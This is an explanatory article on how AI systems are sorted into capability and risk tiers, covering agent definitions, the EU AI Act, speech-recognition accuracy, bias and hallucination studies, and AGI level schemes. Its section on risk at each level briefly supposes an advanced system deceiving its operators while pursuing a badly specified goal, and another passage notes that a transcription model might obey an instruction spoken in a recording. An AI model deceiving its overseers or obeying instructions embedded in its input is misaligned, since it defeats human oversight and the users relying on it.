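# Capability tiers for AI systems, from speech-to-text tools to agents that learn from the internet

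## The two ends of the range and the terms used to sort it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in what they can do and how much of it they do without a person. Researchers, lawmakers and AI developers sort them into tiers based on criteria such as how well they perform, how many kinds of task they handle, how far they act alone or how much harm they could cause. A system's tier can determine how thoroughly its developer tests it, who has to supervise it and what legal duties apply to it.

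The range runs from a tool that turns a recording into text and then stops, to an agent whose user types "go online and learn all you can about this subject" and leaves it to work alone. The user hasn't specified what the agent should deliver or when it has learned enough, so the agent must decide which pages to open, which leads to follow and what to do after following them.

Most systems in use lie somewhere between. Five examples mark out the range.

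| Example system | What goes in | What comes out | Who chooses the steps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription tool | A recording of speech | The spoken words as text | The developer, in advance | At the end of the recording |
| Voice assistant | A short spoken request, such as "set a timer for ten minutes" | A spoken answer or one simple action | The developer, who wrote a routine for each kind of request | After that answer or action |
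| Chat assistant | Typed messages on almost any subject | Text, including drafts and computer code | The user, one message at a time | After each reply |
| Task agent with tools | A goal with a definite result, such as a spreadsheet comparing three suppliers' prices | The result, plus any changes the agent made on the way | The agent, within the permissions its user grants | When it reaches the result, or when a person or a spending limit halts it |
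| Open-ended learning agent | A broad instruction and access to the internet | Notes, new questions and whatever actions the search involved | The agent, which also picks its own subgoals | Only when a person or a limit halts it |

The table lists types of systems rather than specific products. Its voice assistant is the older kind, with a fixed set of skills. A newer one that runs on a language model is closer to a chat assistant that accepts speech.

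The task agent and the open-ended agent may run on identical software but have different goals. An open-ended goal has no finished state, so the agent must keep choosing subgoals for as long as it runs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents by the complexity of the goals they can handle and reserves the top grade, "unbounded", for systems that can generate their own goals and interpret underspecified objectives. Any user can give an agent an underspecified objective such as "Learn all you can", but doing so does not give the agent the ability to pursue it well.

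### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a speech recognition network or a language model. An AI system is one or more models together with the interface, tools, memory and permissions through which people use them. The European Union's AI Act defines "AI system" but not "AI model", according to *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's research service. The study offers a working definition of a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, which makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs.

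The same model can be part of two very different systems. When people used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, in a chat window, it took in text and returned text, and it affected the world only through the person reading the reply. Anthropic also offered a set-up in which the model received screenshots and could move a cursor and click, so it could fill in a booking form instead of only explaining how to do so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a single model's profile may vary enormously with its tools and surroundings, so they favour assessing each deployment afresh. A tier assigned to the model alone would miss this variation.

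An agent's tools do not determine how independently it works either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, attributes an agent's autonomy to how someone has configured the system. The configuration determines how many actions the agent takes before a person looks. Two agents with the same browser and email account can take the same actions, but one may ask for confirmation before every click while the other works through fifty steps from a single prompt.

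An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the field has no standard definition and that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (an LLM is a large language model). OpenAI's definition depends on the delegated result and Anthropic's on who controls the process. A fixed script that calls a language model at each of five preset stages might therefore meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's. An older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and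 acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. On the stricter meaning, only the last two of the five example systems are agents.

The loose vocabulary causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which users did not know when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to prompt it at all because they could not tell how much it would do in response.

### Capability, performance, generality and autonomy

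Capability is what a system can do when competent people test it, whether or not its developer allows it in use. If a chat assistant declines to write a computer virus but testers can get one by rewording the request, the assistant has that capability.

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people who have the skill. The AI Act instead defines it as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 3*). A transcription tool that met its maker's modest promise could perform well in this legal sense even if any competent typist would do better.

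Generality is the range of distinct tasks a system can do competently. A narrow system does one task or a small fixed set. A general-purpose model, which the AI Act defines separately, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving its steps.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats performance, generality and autonomy as separate scales. However, it measures generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so a system's generality depends on the target chosen. A chat assistant may look very general if the target is the level of an untrained adult, and much narrower if it is the level of a specialist in each field.

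Apart from that, the properties can vary independently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four well-known systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Efficacy means how much a system can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
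| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chat assistant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four but can do little except drive. ChatGPT-3.5 can handle a far wider range of tasks but needs a person's input at every turn. AlphaGo gets the same autonomy score as Claude with tools because it picks its moves unaided, but it can affect only the outcome of a game. The scores are the two researchers' own judgements, not measurements, of systems that are now old, and the researchers say that turning the scales into consistent measurements needs further work. Still, the ordering is hard to dispute, and it is enough to show that a system can score high on one scale without scoring high on the others.

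Different decisions determine a system's performance, generality and autonomy. Performance on a task depends largely on the training that went into that task, and generality on how broad the training was. Autonomy depends on how someone sets the system up. A developer can raise it in an afternoon by deleting a confirmation step, without changing the model. Performance and autonomy are linked in practice, because an agent that often makes mistakes will not accomplish much on its own and few people will want to leave it unsupervised. That is a reason to be cautious about granting autonomy, but a careless operator can still grant it.

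### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a recent version of an older scheme that has only three classes. Artificial narrow intelligence performs a single narrow function at human level or better and cannot adapt to new goals and contexts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can. Artificial superintelligence would go beyond human ability, and might emerge if an AGI repeatedly improved itself.

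Mark Gubrud was the first to use the middle term, "artificial general intelligence", and in 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it to Ben Goertzel for a book, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The term gave researchers a name for the goal of building broadly intelligent machines when most working programs did one thing. Legg also co-wrote the *Levels of AGI* scheme, which divides AGI into grades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term "superintelligence" to a wide readership.

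The three classes are too coarse for sorting the systems that exist. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes a table of terms that lists image recognition software, voice assistants, chess programs and AlphaFold as "narrow AI". AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it as superhuman because it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. An email spam filter is also narrow, since it too has one task. The label "narrow" therefore describes the breadth of what AlphaFold and a spam filter do, but not the enormous differences in how well they do it and in the consequences.

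The upper boundary of the narrow class is also hard to draw. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* lists ChatGPT with Siri and Alexa as narrow systems, while acknowledging that some people think current models already exceed that level. A program that writes poems and debugs software hardly performs "a single narrow function", but it falls short of doing almost everything a human can do, and the scheme has no class in between.

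Aguirre's table is finer here, dividing general-purpose AI into several grades, but the higher grades each require several properties at once. Full AGI, as he defines it, autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. A system that could do the same tasks equally well but waited for approval at every step would have no obvious place in the table.

### The legal definition of an AI system

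The AI Act defines which software it covers before sorting it, and the definition is broad. Article 3, as the European Commission publishes it, requires an AI system to run on machines and to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input what to produce, such as a forecast, text, a suggestion or a decision, and this output must be able to affect a physical or digital environment. The system may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to.

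The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers the whole range because the minimum is so low. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is independent enough if it produces an output that no human controlled or exactly specified, even if a person entered the input by hand. A transcription tool meets this standard, as does an open-ended agent at the far extreme. The Commission's examples of AI systems include spam filters and speech recognition.

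Most of what falls outside is software that follows rules written by people or does very simple statistics, such as a database query, an ordinary spreadsheet, or a forecast that repeats last week's average temperature. The Commission's exclusions also include a chess program that searches through moves and judges positions by preset rules, though Aguirre's table would count such a program as narrow AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

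Under this definition, software must have some autonomy to count as an AI system, but the definition does not rank AI systems by how much they have. The European Commission does, however, regard the level of autonomy as an important consideration when a provider plans human oversight.

### Sorting by capability and sorting by risk

A capability ranking sorts systems by what they can do, while a risk ranking sorts them by the harm their use may cause. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend on where the system is used. A transcription tool carries little risk when it captions a podcast but more when it enters a dose in a patient's record, even if its error rate is the same.

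The Act sorts AI systems mainly by risk, so the European Commission says the vast majority of systems that meet its definition will face no requirements. A crude system that screens job applicants may have many more duties than a very capable one in a harmless use.

One weakness of risk tiers is that they can group systems with almost nothing in common. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that the same tier can include both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant, although the two differ in how well their outputs can be explained, how bias gets into them and who answers for mistakes. They propose sorting systems by technical type instead, from hand-coded rules, through learned models that experts can or cannot inspect, to general-purpose and finally agentic systems. They separate two types only where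 the difference matters for public values such as accountability.

Even this careful scheme conflates autonomy with generality. Rystrøm and colleagues treat agentic systems as a subset of general-purpose ones because developers usually build agents from general-purpose models. Yet they give autonomous vehicles as an example of agentic systems, and a driverless car is highly autonomous but not very general, as Waymo's scores show. Someone who inferred broad abilities from the word "agentic" would misjudge such a car.

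Researchers often draw mistaken conclusions about one kind of AI from studies of another. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31% used one kind of system to motivate the work but studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support.

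## Speech recognition and the risks of a single-task system

The transcription tool is the narrowest of the five example systems. People use such tools to caption podcasts, and to transcribe what patients tell doctors and what prisoners say on the phone. Mistakes have much more serious consequences in some of these uses than in others, so the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors.

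### From sound wave to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a computer measures that signal many times a second (16,000 times is usual for speech). These raw measurements are hard to match to words, because no two people produce the same wave when they say the same thing. Most recognisers therefore convert them into spectral features, which record how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. Software cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures each slice's energy in a set of frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches the resolution of human hearing. Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI first released in 2022, uses 80 bands in most versions and 128 in large-v3. It processes at most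 thirty seconds of audio at a time, or 3,000 slices.

Next, a neural network called the encoder turns the grid into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector describes a moment of sound in the context of what comes before and after it. The recogniser needs this context because speakers run words together and pronounce the "t" in "tea" differently from the "t" in "butter".

The decoder then turns the vectors into text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by how much knowledge of language the decoder contains. The simplest design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), has no language model. It picks a character or a blank for each moment of sound, merges repeats and removes the blanks, so that "cc-aa-t" becomes "cat". Whisper's decoder produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on both the audio and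 the text so far. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, from which the decoder also learned which words tend to follow which. In the newest design, the decoder is a large language model already trained on written text.

Knowledge of language helps when the sound is unclear. If a cough hides the last word of "the pharmacist filled the prescription", a decoder trained on millions of sentences can often supply it. The same decoder may also produce a plausible sentence when the audio contains no speech.

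### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy compares the machine's transcript with one made by a careful human. Word error rate (WER) is defined as:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a doctor says "give the patient fifteen milligrams tonight" and the tool outputs "give patient fifty milligrams tonight please". The tool has dropped "the", replaced "fifteen" with "fifty" and added "please". Three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. Correcting either the number or the missing "the" would lower the WER to 33%, although only the wrong number could hurt the patient. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found that measures of changes in meaning exposed biases against some speakers that WER had hidden.

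Evaluators must also decide which differences count as errors. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, remove punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um" before scoring, and treat "zero" and "0" as the same word. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenWER*, analysed 52 languages and found that preparing the text with rules fitted to each language, instead of common software, lowered the measured WER by up to 25 percentage points, although the recognisers were no better. Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluators prepared the text in the same way.

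### Results on clean and difficult speech

The leaderboard run by Srivastav and colleagues covered 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. On English recordings of up to thirty seconds, the lowest WER was 5.42%, from a model by the company Cohere, and Whisper large-v3 scored 7.44%. Error rates were higher on longer recordings, where the best system, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, scored 7.32% and Whisper large-v3 scored 11.2%.

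These averages combine very different kinds of speech. Cohere (2026) reports a WER of 1.25% for its model on clean audiobook recordings, 8.15% on meetings and 10.84% on companies' earnings calls. The model makes about one error per 80 words of an audiobook, but one per nine words of an earnings call.

Developers can also tune a model to a public test without making it better on other recordings. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The leaderboard now includes private recordings, with separate averages for scripted and conversational speech and for American and other accents. Its default ranking still uses only the public tests, so a buyer who looks only at that ranking will miss these differences.

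### Differences between speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Even Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the five, had rates of 27% and 15%. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers' had unusable transcripts.

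The team then looked for the cause. The systems' vocabularies contained 98% to 99% of the words each group used, and public language models could predict the Black speakers' sentences more easily, on average, than the white speakers'. The gap was also just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. This suggested that the systems were worse at matching the Black speakers' sounds to words, so the team recommended more varied training recordings.

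Those systems are now old, but later researchers have found similar gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average error rates of 20% for African American and 15% for white speakers in the Pacific Northwest, and higher rates for Chicanx and Yakama speakers. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on recordings in which speakers from every group read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest WER on all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. That gap is much smaller than the 2020 gap in percentage points but larger as a ratio. Prompted reading is also easier to transcribe than interview speech, so neither comparison reliably measures progress.

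Larger models and more data have not reliably closed the gap in accuracy between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. For each dataset, it compared the word error rate (WER) for a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, with that for the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points and shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. From one system to the next, the WER for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points. The systems came from different teams with different aims, so such a rise does not necessarily mean that a developer made its own product worse. But developers could easily miss one, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

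### Sentences that nobody spoke

A transcript can also contain whole sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short segments of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Hallucinated text tended to change from one run to the next, so the team ran the segments twice, in April and May 2023. They used software to find transcripts that differed between the runs and had extra words, then checked those by hand.

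About 1.4% of the transcripts contained hallucinations. Of these, 38% included violent or sexual content, invented details such as names and illnesses, or phrases such as "thank you for watching" that made the speaker sound like a broadcaster. In one case a speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and the transcript added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Hallucinations were more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence or background noise, and speakers with aphasia paused more. The true rates were probably higher, since the method missed any false sentence that came out the same both times.

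When the team retested Whisper in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 segments that had caused hallucinations still did. None of the 187 caused hallucinations in five competing companies' systems, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, the team had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show how often other systems fail on other recordings. Later tests do not support the team's conclusion. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers from outside the Whisper family produced text for 25% to 29% of the noise recordings in the test set.

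Whisper itself still does this. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) that large-v3 produced text for 87% of clips without speech. Adjusting the encoder's internal signals cut this to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Earlier tests by Barański and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of only 40.3% for large-v3 and showed that the rate varied with clip length. None of these figures gives the error rate for an ordinary interview. WER cannot measure this failure because it divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero in a clip without speech.

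Hallucinations also occur during normal speech. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 17.6% for a Whisper model one-sixth its size. About half of its errors were extra words. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". All five recognisers in the test that were built around a full language model added far fewer words, although one might expect them to hallucinate more. The researchers attribute differences in fairness between accents more to how heavily the encoder compresses the sound than to the size of the language model.

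Problems in Whisper can also affect other products. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper is still the model that services run, and developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts.

A human checker may not notice a hallucination. *Careless Whisper*, by Koenecke and colleagues, points out that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". But a fluent hallucinated sentence contains no such clue, so only someone who listens to the recording can find it.

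### Transcription products with a general model inside

At least six of the ten most accurate systems on the March 2026 leaderboard use a large language model as the decoder. Srivastav and colleagues note that such a decoder can also work on its own as a text language model. A tool that shows users only a record button and a page of text may therefore run on a model that can do much more than transcribe speech.

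Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal ranked ninth for transcription, with a WER of 6.02%, but it can also follow instructions about sound. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it and 25 other audio-language models on 32 kinds of task that go well beyond transcription. In one, speakers add, remove and move items on a list during a conversation, and the model has to give the final list. In another, the model has to work out what a machine does from its noise. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 63% on memory, 58% on knowledge and 47% on reasoning. On a smaller set of questions that people also answered, six models outscored the human participants overall, though all six were worse than people at telling fine differences between sounds.

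General models can also do the transcription tool's job. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tests seven leading commercial models on long videos in six languages, asking the models to identify who spoke, when, and what they said. Using a general model does not remove differences in accuracy between speakers. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), two commercial voice systems answered about 94% of spoken questions correctly for General American voices, but only 88% and 90% for Mandarin-accented ones.

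A product of this kind is a narrow system with a general-purpose model inside. The vendor could add summaries or advice by changing the model's instructions, without training a new model. The model might also follow an instruction spoken in the recording when it should only transcribe it. The European Commission gives a model that can only transcribe as an example of one that is not general-purpose. A CTC recogniser cannot summarise, advise or follow instructions, so a buyer needs to know which model the product contains as well as which features it offers.

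### One tool in four uses

Some specialised models, such as those that could help design a pathogen, are dangerous because of their capabilities, but the harm from transcription depends mainly on how people use the text.

Podcast notes carry the least risk. A wrong word may embarrass a guest, but the audio is usually public and the host can correct the page.

In a medical record, one wrong word can change a dose, and a hallucination could add a drug that nobody prescribed. Doctors and nurses who never heard the conversation may act on the note months later. If the clinic deletes the recording, they can't check the note against it. Reviewing each note before signing it will catch many errors, but a tired doctor may miss a plausible one.

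In court, the other side can demand the recording and dispute the transcript, a safeguard that most medical notes lack. But a defendant without a good lawyer may never compare the two and find the errors. A defendant with a minority accent or a speech disorder is also more likely to have a false statement in the file.

Accurate transcripts can also do harm in mass surveillance. An agency that once needed a person to listen to each call can search every call for a name or phrase, and better recognition makes the search more effective. Even a tool that isn't the most accurate could be used this way. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 ranked only tenth on the leaderboard, but Srivastav and colleagues measured it at 3,390 times the speed of speech on a single chip, which is fast enough to transcribe a million hours of calls in about twelve days. Lowering the error rate would reduce false suspicion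 but would not protect the privacy of people whose words the tool transcribes correctly.

### Risk classes in the AI Act

A system's risk class under the AI Act depends mainly on its provider's intended purpose for it. The Act bans some uses and imposes heavy duties for others, classed as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For some systems, the only duties concern transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. One product can fall into more than one category.

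| Class | Example involving speech | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Inferring employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk: uses that the Act lists | Scoring job applicants from recorded interviews | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: AI in regulated products | Voice control of a surgical robot | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | A voice assistant that answers a company's phone | 2 August 2026 for most duties |
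| No specific duties | Captioning a podcast | Not applicable |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's two high-risk dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

The listed uses cover fields such as employment, policing and the courts, but Article 6(3) exempts some systems within them. The exemption applies if a system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One ground is that the system performs a "narrow procedural task". The Act's preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Another is that the system only prepares material for a later assessment,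 for which the preamble mentions speech processing as part of file handling. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it before putting the system on the market. It cannot use the exemption for a listed system that profiles people.

Transcription seems to fit either ground, but a system with a narrow task can still influence a decision. If a transcript adds a threat that a suspect never made, it may change the verdict. A provider that considered only how simple the task is, and not errors such as those reported in *Careless Whisper*, would underestimate the risk.

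Much transcription may fall outside the high-risk class even without the exemption. The Act's list does not include ordinary medical note-taking, so a dictation tool would normally be high-risk only as part of a medical device that needs independent assessment. The list does cover systems that help judges research and interpret facts or law. Typing up a hearing is probably an administrative task outside it, but establishing what a suspect said on a muffled recording comes closer to interpreting facts. The listed police uses include profiling suspects but not transcription by itself, so software that builds profiles from intercepted calls could be high-risk while the recogniser that supplies the text is not. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so it does not cover an intelligence agency's transcription of phone calls for that purpose.

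## Levels of performance from unskilled to superhuman

Comparing each AI system with people who do the same task puts different systems on a common scale. A transcription tool's word error rate, for example, can't be compared directly with a chess program's win rate or the quality of a chat assistant's essays, and it doesn't show whether a trained typist would make fewer mistakes. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their Levels of AGI scheme on comparison with people in 2023 and have revised it since.

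### Five levels, narrow and general

The scheme is a grid whose rows are levels of performance. One column is for narrow systems and the other is for general systems, which must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
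| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
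| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate, and the language model placements date from September 2023. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version.

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people in the comparison. From Level 2 upwards, those people are adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the step from Level 1 to Level 2 large. A program that translates French better than anyone who doesn't know the language, but worse than 70% of those who do, is still at Level 1 (Emerging).

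A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues judged it only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy, so they classed it as "Emerging AGI". A Competent AGI could be Superhuman at some tasks if it matched the median skilled adult at most of the others.

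The levels describe what a system can do when used skillfully. DALL-E 2 is Expert because it draws better than most people, but Morris and colleagues think it may be only Competent in practice, since many users can't write the prompts that produce its best images. Some people sell prompts to these users.

### The six principles behind the grid

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier accounts of AGI, including the Turing test and the definition in OpenAI's charter, and used them to derive six requirements for a useful definition.

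1. It should concern what a system can do, whatever the process inside. A system doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do.
2. It should require both breadth and good performance. A model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong has not mastered it.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A robot body is optional.
4. It should depend on what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it. Otherwise a law that kept a system off the market would also stop it from counting as AGI.
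5. Tests should resemble tasks that people value, even if those are harder to score automatically.
6. It should mark stages along the way instead of a single finish line.

Because of the sixth principle, the grid can include rival definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI because they could do so many things, and Morris and colleagues put that definition at Emerging. Shane Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Competent. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is closer to Exceptional. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a model is AGI even when they agree about what it can do.

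### The five example systems on the grid

The voice assistant is the easiest to place, since Siri and its rivals appear in the grid as Competent Narrow AI.

The transcription tool is narrow too, but its level depends on the recording. A model that matches a good typist on a clean audiobook may fall well short on an earnings call. Speed complicates the comparison, because no typist can work at thousands of times the speed of speech. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 follow-up that Morris and Legg co-wrote, treats speed as a separate quantity to measure alongside accuracy.

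The chat assistant was Emerging AGI in 2023. Its level today is in dispute.

A task agent may deserve a different level from the chat assistant even if both run on the same model, because the agent has tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, since that is what people use, and giving the same tools to the people it is compared with. Tools can change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests an agent's memory if the agent can search the internet. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, agents still fail about one attempt in three. To assign a level based on that figure, we would need to know how often skilled people fail at the same tasks.

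The open-ended learning agent is the hardest to assign to a level because its work never produces a final score to compare with people's scores. Evaluators could still grade parts of the work, such as the accuracy of its notes or whether it asks for help at sensible moments.

### Risk at each level

Morris and colleagues also use the levels to anticipate risks. They expect most harm from narrow systems at any level, and from general systems below Expert AGI, to come from how people use them, whether by accident or out of malice. Emerging and Competent systems also make many mistakes. Expert AGI should make fewer, but it could replace workers in one industry after another. The most extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to appear at Exceptional and above, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them while pursuing a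 badly specified goal.

Superhuman performance is not dangerous by itself. Among narrow systems, Stockfish beats every human at chess and endangers nobody, and AlphaFold can't deceive its operators. But a narrow system that designed poisons better than any chemist would also belong in the column where harm comes mainly from human misuse, and a single misuse might kill thousands of people. The size of the possible harm depends on the task, which the performance level doesn't specify.

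The link between job loss and Expert AGI looks weaker in 2026. A job requires only some of the tasks that people can do, so a system could replace workers in one occupation while still being poor at most other tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers. If she is right, programmers could lose work to a model that is far below Expert level on most cognitive tasks.

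*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares current AI abilities with the requirements of occupations. It finds AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding people and taking responsibility. Job losses also depend on regulation and employers' choices, so the measure does not forecast them. Still, the pattern suggests that exposure begins with jobs whose tasks are easy to codify, long before any system reaches the 90th percentile across the board.

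Extreme risks could arrive early for the same reason. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might master chemical engineering before it acquires strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could still be rated Emerging overall. They lean towards having any future test of AGI cover dangerous abilities, in a secure environment, but acknowledge that a public test could help malicious developers train for those abilities.

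### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its staff a different scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Chatbots converse. Reasoners solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. Agents can act for a user for several days, according to PYMNTS' summary of the report. Innovators help with invention, and the last stage is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

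OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the term AGI does not appear on the list of stages. The omission was striking because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft at the time covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

Each stage describes a different kind of work and depends on a different property. Reasoners need skill at solving problems, while agents need to keep working without a person. A system can therefore meet a later stage without meeting an earlier one. A system that spends three days sorting invoices on its own would qualify as an agent even if it could not solve doctoral-level problems. AlphaFold helps scientists develop drugs, which makes it something like an innovator, but it cannot hold a conversation.

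### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. More than 50 experts helped develop them over five years. The indicators cover nine abilities, from language to handling objects, each with its own five-level scale. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between mark milestones in the development of AI. Where good tests don't exist, experts supply the rating.

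The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024 at Level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at Level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each rating describes the best systems in that field, so no single system had all nine abilities at those levels. GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, only just reached Level 3 in language, because it hallucinated and reasoned unreliably. It was rated Level 2 in social interaction, as was Sony's robot AIBO. GPT-4o remembered social information well but had no body, whereas AIBO had a body and basic perception but could solve only simple problems.

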